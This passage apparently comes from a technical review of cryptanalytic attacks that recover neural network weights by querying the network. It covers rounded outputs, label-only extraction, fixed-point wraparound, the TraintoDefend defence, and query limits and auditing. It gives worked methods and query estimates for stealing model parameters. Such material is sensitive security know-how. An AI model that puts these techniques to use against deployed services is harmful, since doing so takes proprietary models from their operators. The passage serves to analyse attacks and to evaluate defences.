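When one neuron switches, every row of the Jacobian difference points along its weight row, but the direction can be measured more accurately from outputs on which the neuron has more weight. Suppose the second neuron of the example contributes to two outputs, with weights −0.4 and 1.2. The two rows of the Jacobian difference are then −0.4 · (1, −1) and 1.2 · (1, −1). If each measured entry has an independent error of about 0.01, the relative error is 2.5% in the first row and 0.83% in the second. Combining the rows in proportion to their output weights reduces the relative error to 0.79%. Scaling both rows to the same length and averaging them would leave 1.3%, because the weaker row would count as much as the stronger one. The singular value decomposition finds roughly the right proportions from the measured matrix, so the attacker does not need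 to know the output weights.

Using the pooled estimate instead of the first row alone reduced the angular error at 32 bits by a factor of 13 on random weights and 18 on trained ones. This error measure grows with the square of the angle, so the angle shrank by a factor of about 4. If the networks had ten outputs, one for each digit, that is close to what averaging predicts: a factor of √10, or about 3.2, if the outputs were equally strong, and more if the first was weak. At 16 bits, pooling reduced the angular error about eightfold on random weights but made it slightly worse on trained ones.

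Long windows help only if the attacker can tell when a window leaves the linear region. At 32 bits, arithmetic errors in the consistency test's short step can hide the change of slope at a boundary, which is why so many of the accepted windows crossed one. Longer windows reduced the arithmetic error, but mixing gradients from different regions introduced a larger error.

The midpoint comparison might work better here because its residual grows as a window extends further past a kink, whereas the signal in the consistency test depends on the fixed length of the short step. Abad and colleagues leave a more reliable region test to future work and do not report trying the midpoint comparison.

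They attribute the failure of long windows at low precision to such crossings. This explanation fits the 32-bit results but not all of the 16-bit ones. At 16 bits, far fewer accepted windows crossed a boundary, and crossings were rarer for trained weights than for random ones. Yet long windows reduced the angular error on random weights from 0.049 to 0.024 but increased it on trained weights from 0.38 to 0.79. Something else must have contributed, perhaps gradient jumps too weak to distinguish from arithmetic errors. With only 20 trained cases, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

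At 64 bits, the bias error fell from about 10^−10 for the single-output baseline to a few times 10^−15 for the pooled estimators with long windows. This improvement must come mainly from the longer windows, because the pooled estimator with short windows had bias errors of 3.6 × 10^−10 on random weights and 1.0 × 10^−10 on trained ones, no better overall than the baseline's. Their explanation, that the improvement comes from using all outputs, has a similar problem, since the short-window estimator also uses all outputs.

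### How errors grow in deeper networks

Low precision harms extraction more in deeper networks, where errors compound from layer to layer. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tests an attack on a shortened version of MobileNetv1, an image-recognition network. The attack works with class labels and uses physical measurements of the device to learn about individual neurons. With 32-bit data, the largest weight error grew from 2^−18.9 (about 2 × 10^−6) in the first layer to 2^−4.3 (about 0.05) in the last hidden layer. When the attacker located critical points more precisely, the error grew from 2^−46.6 to 2^−15.3 (about 2.5 × 10^−5).

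Higher precision did not stop the growth, which was even faster in the second case, but the starting accuracy was much higher, so more could be lost. The refinement step of Carlini and colleagues would help by doubling the number of correct bits, but only up to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, so it cannot be expected to bring a 32-bit network's weights to 64-bit accuracy.

An attacker may need only a 32-bit copy of the network. Foerster and colleagues found that they could then skip the refinement from 32-bit to 64-bit precision. On ten networks trained on random data, the refinement had taken 26% to 82% of the time needed to recover a layer's weight rows up to sign.

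Foerster and colleagues also determined neurons' signs equally well with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit calculations. These were probably the attacker's calculations rather than the network's, because the sign test typically changes the output by only about 10^−9, which would be lost to rounding in a 16-bit output of ordinary size.

### Wraparound in fixed-point arithmetic

Low precision can also give an attacker new information. Privacy-preserving machine learning lets a service run a network on data that it cannot read, and many of its methods represent numbers as integers of limited size. A result that is too large wraps around to the other end of the range without warning. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the resulting discontinuities to recover weights.

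A simplified case shows why they are so easy to detect. Suppose a system uses 16-bit integers in steps of 1/256, so it can represent numbers from −128 to just below 128. In the two-neuron example with x2 = 0.2, the first neuron's input reaches 128 at x1 = 127.9 and wraps around to −128, which the ReLU turns into zero. The neuron's contribution to the output drops by 0.6 · 128 = 76.8, almost 20,000 times the rounding step.

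The drop occurs wherever x1 + 0.5x2 = 128, a line parallel to the neuron's critical hyperplane. An attacker who locates several points on this line obtains the direction of the weight row without measuring any slopes. Rounding hardly interferes because the drop is large and the points can be far apart.

This also works for smooth activation functions, which lack the kinks that conventional attacks look for. An earlier method by Asselineau and colleagues handles many such functions but needs high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues report recovering every parameter at much lower precision. They tested eight networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and eight networks with layers wider than their inputs. On the networks with wider layers, they recovered all parameters when the activation function was smooth and unbounded.

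In the simplified case, the attacker has to submit inputs large enough to cause an overflow. An operator could therefore block the attack by restricting the inputs or by using integers wide enough that no permitted input makes an intermediate result overflow.

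## What very coarse outputs still reveal

Even when rounding makes slopes impossible to estimate, an attacker can locate the jumps in the returned value by bisection. The jumps occur along surfaces in input space whose shape depends on the weights. Attacks on classifiers that return only a label rely entirely on such surfaces.

### Rounding thresholds as surfaces

The returned value changes from level k to level k + 1 where f(x) = (k + ½)s. Inside a linear region, this threshold surface is flat and perpendicular to the gradient. Where it meets a critical hyperplane, the gradient changes and the surface bends.

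Suppose the oracle rounds the output of the two-neuron example to whole numbers, so s = 1 and N = 1. If both inputs must lie between −1 and 1, the true output ranges from −0.1 to 1.0 and the oracle returns only 0 or 1. The attacker learns from each answer whether f(x) is above or below 0.5. The oracle therefore acts as a two-class classifier that returns one label when f(x) − 0.5 is positive and the other label otherwise.

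The surface f(x) = 0.5 consists of two straight pieces. It follows the line 2x1 + x2 = 4/3 where only the first neuron is active, and the line 2x1 + 7x2 = 0 where both are. The pieces meet at (0.778, −0.222), on the second neuron's critical line.

To find the gradient's direction, the attacker starts at a point on the surface f(x) = 0.5, such as (0.5, 0.333), increases x1 by 0.01, and then varies x2 until the point is on the surface again. This takes a decrease of 0.02 in x2, so the gradient's first component is twice its second. The true gradient, (0.6, 0.3), has this ratio, but the attacker can't determine its length this way, because f(x) − 0.5 and any positive multiple of it produce the same answers.

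### Weight rows from bends

Without the gradients' lengths, the attacker cannot subtract one gradient from the other to get the gradient jump. The directions on the two sides of the bend are (2, 1) and (2, 7), and their difference, (0, 6), is not a multiple of the weight row (1, −1). The weight row must still be a linear combination of the two directions. In a network with 20 inputs, this reduces the 19 unknown ratios between the row's entries to one unknown number. The attacker can usually find that number from another bend of the same neuron.

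With only two inputs, each bend is a point, and two points determine a critical line. The surface f(x) = 0.5 has only one bend. If the oracle accepts larger inputs, however, it also returns other whole numbers, and their thresholds have bends too:

| Threshold | Position of the bend | Neuron that switches |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0.5 | (0.778, −0.222) | second |
| f(x) = 1.5 | (1.889, 0.889) | second |
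| f(x) = −0.5 | (0.833, −1.667) | first |
| f(x) = −1.5 | (1.667, −3.333) | first |

The line through the upper two points has direction (1, 1), so the second neuron's weight row is a multiple of (1, −1). The lower two points give a multiple of (1, 0.5) for the first neuron. The attacker has found both rows, up to scale, from outputs rounded to whole numbers, without estimating a slope from levels.

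The gradient directions then give the signs and output weights. In terms of the two rows, (2, 1) is 2 · (1, 0.5) + 0 · (1, −1), while (2, 7) is 6 · (1, 0.5) − 4 · (1, −1). The second neuron is therefore inactive on one side of the bend and active on the other, and the output weights are in the ratio 6 to −4. The known spacing of the thresholds fixes the scale. Where only the first neuron is active, the surfaces for 0.5 and 1.5 are 1.49 apart, so the gradient's length is 1/1.49, or 0.67.

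An attacker who sees only whether the output is above 0.5 would never see the first neuron switch. The output on that neuron's critical line is at most 0.1, so the decision boundary never reaches that line. A copy that treats the neuron as always active still gives the correct label for every input, but its numerical outputs are wrong wherever the neuron should be off.

### Extraction from labels alone

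*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong et al., 2024) presented the first label-only attack that in theory recovers a functionally equivalent ReLU network, up to a positive factor. The attacker sees only whether a single output is positive. The attack finds points on the decision boundary, where the label changes, and recovers the local affine function at each, again up to a positive factor.

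For n hidden neurons, the attack needs n + 1 boundary points with particular combinations of active neurons. Labels do not show which neurons are active, so the attack has to try many selections of points. The number of queries is proportional to 2^n, and the computation to n · 2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the second expression is about 8 million for four neurons and 3 × 10^34 for ten. The attack is therefore infeasible even for the 20-10-1 networks in the rounding experiments.

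Chen and colleagues tested networks with at most four hidden neurons, though some had about 100,000 parameters because they had many inputs. Extracting a 25120-4-1 network took about 107 million queries, and the copy agreed with the original on all of a million random inputs. Accurate extraction depended on locating boundary points precisely. For a 2048-4-1 network, tightening the search tolerance from 10^−12 to 10^−14 reduced the largest parameter error from 7 × 10^−4 to 5 × 10^−6 and increased the number of queries only from 10.5 million to 12 million.

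*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential search by using bends in the decision boundary. The attack follows a flat piece of the boundary until it bends, measures the boundary's direction on both sides and calculates where the two pieces intersect. It then looks for bends that could belong to the same neuron and combines them into a row of the weight matrix. Like the earlier attacks, it works layer by layer.

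To find a neuron's sign, the attack follows the boundary away from the bend on each side and measures the distance until a neuron in a later layer switches. This distance is usually shorter on the side where the neuron is active, because an active neuron contributes to the changes in later layers. A single comparison can be wrong, so the attack combines many.

Carlini and colleagues report extracting all 935,370 parameters of their largest target, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the sign recovery on trained networks was a white-box proof of concept. It calculated boundary directions from the true weights and read neuron switches from the network's internal states. A later version of the 2025 paper includes a complete black-box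 extraction, but of an artificial network whose weights did not come from training. The 832-neuron result therefore supports the method but does not show that an outsider could have carried out every step using labels alone.

Another objection is that the attack does not always run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time can grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) make this case in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The polynomial-time claim assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries, but a neuron produces a bend only where it switches between active and inactive. In trained networks, they found neurons that stayed active under a very large number of queries, and the number needed to see some neurons switch grew exponentially with depth.

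Omitting a neuron that is always inactive does no harm to the copy, but one that is always active contributes to every later layer, so omitting it introduces errors that can stop the attack. Ito and colleagues therefore recover its effect from the bends of neurons in the next layer, a technique they call cross-layer extraction. The copy then matches the original as long as the neuron stays active, much like the copy in the two-neuron example, which treats the first neuron as permanently active.

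Their 2026 attack uses this technique but replaces the sign test. It compares each weight row with the boundary directions already measured on the two sides of the neuron's bends, instead of walking along the boundary. The similarity varies more on the active side, which reveals the sign. This takes no extra queries if the attacker has enough bends. With 50 bends per neuron, the attack found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of an MNIST network, excluding neurons that never switched.

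Ito and colleagues then fully extracted networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using only black-box access. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each copy gave the same label as its original on more than 98% of 100,000 normally distributed random inputs. This is stronger evidence of a practical attack than the 832-neuron result, even though the networks are much smaller. Agreement on real images could differ.

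### Is N = 8 safe?

Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding at N = 8 is safe because neither the small-step attack nor their step-spacing attack worked there. They did have preliminary success at N = 8 with two hidden layers, but this is weak evidence against their conclusion because the copy's accuracy may have come from the final fit. Label-only extraction is a more serious problem for their conclusion.

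An attacker can turn any rounded oracle into a two-class classifier by choosing a threshold and recording only whether each answer is above or below it. Every attack on that classifier then works unchanged on the rounded oracle, so rounding at N = 8 cannot be safer than returning a single well-chosen label. It also reveals much more than one label, because with outputs of typical size 1.5 an attacker has hundreds of thresholds to choose from.

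Label-only attacks make the same assumptions as the small-step attack about the network, the permitted inputs and the arithmetic. These assumptions hold in the experiments of Noman and colleagues, and the single output matches the setting of Chen and colleagues exactly.

A useful classifier returns different labels for different inputs, but a very coarse rounding step may put all permitted inputs on one level. In the example with inputs between −1 and 1, the oracle always returns zero at s = 4. A classifier with ten classes also has boundaries between many pairs of classes, any of which may reveal a neuron that the others miss, while a single output with two levels has only one threshold surface. A rounded output with more levels compensates by having more threshold surfaces. It also determines the scale of the function, which labels alone do not.

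The sign test of Carlini and colleagues needs a later hidden layer, so it does not work on a network with only one hidden layer. This is a minor obstacle, because an attacker who has the weight rows can find the signs by expressing boundary directions in terms of those rows, as in the example.

The number of queries does not seem prohibitive either. If each boundary direction takes 30 queries per remaining coordinate, measuring both sides of a bend in a network with 80 inputs takes about 4,700 queries. If all 40 neurons of the 80-40-1 network are equally likely to produce a bend, finding at least two bends for each neuron requires measuring roughly 250 bends, which takes a little over a million queries. Neurons that rarely appear on the boundary would raise this number, but the unsuccessful step-spacing attack on this network at N = 8 used 47.8 million queries.

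This is a calculation, and Noman and colleagues did not try a label-only attack on their rounded networks. Their experiments support the narrower claim that two particular attacks mostly fail at N = 8. Label-only attacks have succeeded on deeper networks, so it would be surprising if a network with one small hidden layer resisted them merely because it returned hundreds of levels instead of a label.

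Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that limiting output precision alone does not generally prevent extraction, citing the step-spacing attack and the label-only attacks. They did not test rounding, and neither set of results directly covers coarsely rounded scalar outputs. But converting a rounded oracle to a classifier connects the two sets and supports their conclusion.

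Wu and colleagues mainly study TraintoDefend, a defence that trains neurons to have similar weights so that they are harder for an attacker to tell apart. The original extraction code recovered none of the protected first-layer weight rows in six networks. Wu and colleagues found that it was wrongly grouping measurements from different neurons. With 784 inputs, it treated two measurements as a match if they agreed on ten coordinates, even if the others differed. They changed the rule to compare all the measured coordinates and the bias, and then recovered every first-layer row, up to sign and scale, with relative errors below 10^−6. As with rounding at N = 32, the defence had stopped the existing code, but the outputs still contained the information needed to recover the weights.

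### Rounded class probabilities

Operators considered rounding long before these attacks, but usually for class probabilities. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted models from services such as Amazon's, which returned probabilities to 16 significant digits. They also tested rounding on softmax regression, which has no hidden neurons. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack using labels alone.

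These results do not transfer directly to ReLU networks. Softmax regression computes one affine function per class over the whole input space, so the attacker has no region boundaries to avoid. Rounding was a better defense for decision trees, where the attack used probabilities to identify leaves. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on several trees, but on two others the attack held up until outputs were rounded to two places.

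Probabilities also differ from the raw outputs in the rest of the literature on ReLU extraction. A classifier with raw outputs z_1, z_2 and so on usually converts them with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), summed over all classes j

The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding raw outputs, log(p_i/p_j) = z_i − z_j, so it is piecewise linear even though the probabilities are not. An attacker can therefore compute this logarithm and measure its slopes as before. The attacker can recover only the differences between raw outputs, because adding the same function to every raw output leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

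With two classes, log(p/(1 − p)) gives the difference directly. Equal rounding steps in p correspond to unequal steps in this difference:

| Probability rounded to two places | Possible difference between the raw outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 2.14 to 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.18 to 5.29 |
| 1.00 | above 5.29 |

Rounding a probability loses little information about the difference between the two logits when the classifier is uncertain, and much more when it is confident, so an attacker would place probe windows near the decision boundary. If the example's output of 0.46 were this difference, the probability would be 0.613. Rounding it to 0.61 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.04 in the difference, comparable to rounding the raw output with N between 5 and 6. The rounding thresholds still lie at known values of the difference, so bisection works as it does for a raw output.

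### Coarser steps, query limits and auditing

Coarser rounding makes outputs less accurate for ordinary users, with the error rising from about 0.1% of the output at N = 8 to a few percent at N = 4. A label is enough for users who only need a yes or no, but those who rank cases, combine several predictions or set their own cut-off may find that many different cases now have the same value. Tramèr and colleagues similarly note that removing confidence values is practical only if legitimate applications can do without them.

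Coarse outputs limit how much an attacker can learn from each query. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, and one with ten possible labels carries at most 3.3 bits. Determining 935,370 unrelated parameters to 20 bits each requires about 19 million bits, and therefore at least about 5.6 million ten-class labels. An approximate copy needs less information. Tramèr and colleagues trained copies of small neural networks using only the labels from about 108,000 queries per network, and the copies agreed with the originals on 99% of test inputs. The originals' weights remained unknown, but an attacker who only wants to use the service for free may not need them.

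A query limit uses this minimum to slow extraction. At 1,000 queries a day, the estimated million queries for the 80-40-1 network would take nearly three years, and the 7.7 million that the step-spacing attack used at N = 32 would take 21 years. An attacker with 100 accounts could cut these times to ten days and eleven weeks, respectively. A strict limit also shuts out honest customers with large batches of data, unless the operator checks who they are and grants exceptions.

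Charging per query is a weaker obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 Amazon charged 10 cents per 1,000 predictions and Google charged at least 50 cents, so a million queries would have cost $100 at Amazon and at least $500 at Google. The researchers' attacks on simple models at Amazon needed at most 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents or less, so neither prices nor reasonable query limits would have stopped them.

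Auditing means checking for suspicious query patterns instead of large numbers of queries. Bisection produces a series of inputs on a straight line with ever smaller gaps, and the final inputs may differ by only 10^−12. Few ordinary users would submit such a series. An attacker can hide the pattern by mixing in normal queries or using several accounts, so the operator would have to store queries and compare them across accounts. Storing queries reduces customers' privacy, and auditing may flag honest users who vary one input at a time to see how the prediction changes. Noman and colleagues did not test query limits or auditing, and Wu and colleagues exclude both from their threat model.

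An operator could also restrict the precision of inputs, since label-only attacks need very precise ones. An image service might accept only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, which would not affect users whose images already have this form. Bisection along one pixel would then stop after eight halvings. An attacker could still make finer changes to the output by raising some pixels and lowering others, so the restriction would not rule out extraction. The label-only attacks described here all assume unrestricted inputs, so their results do not show how accurate the attacks would be under this restriction.
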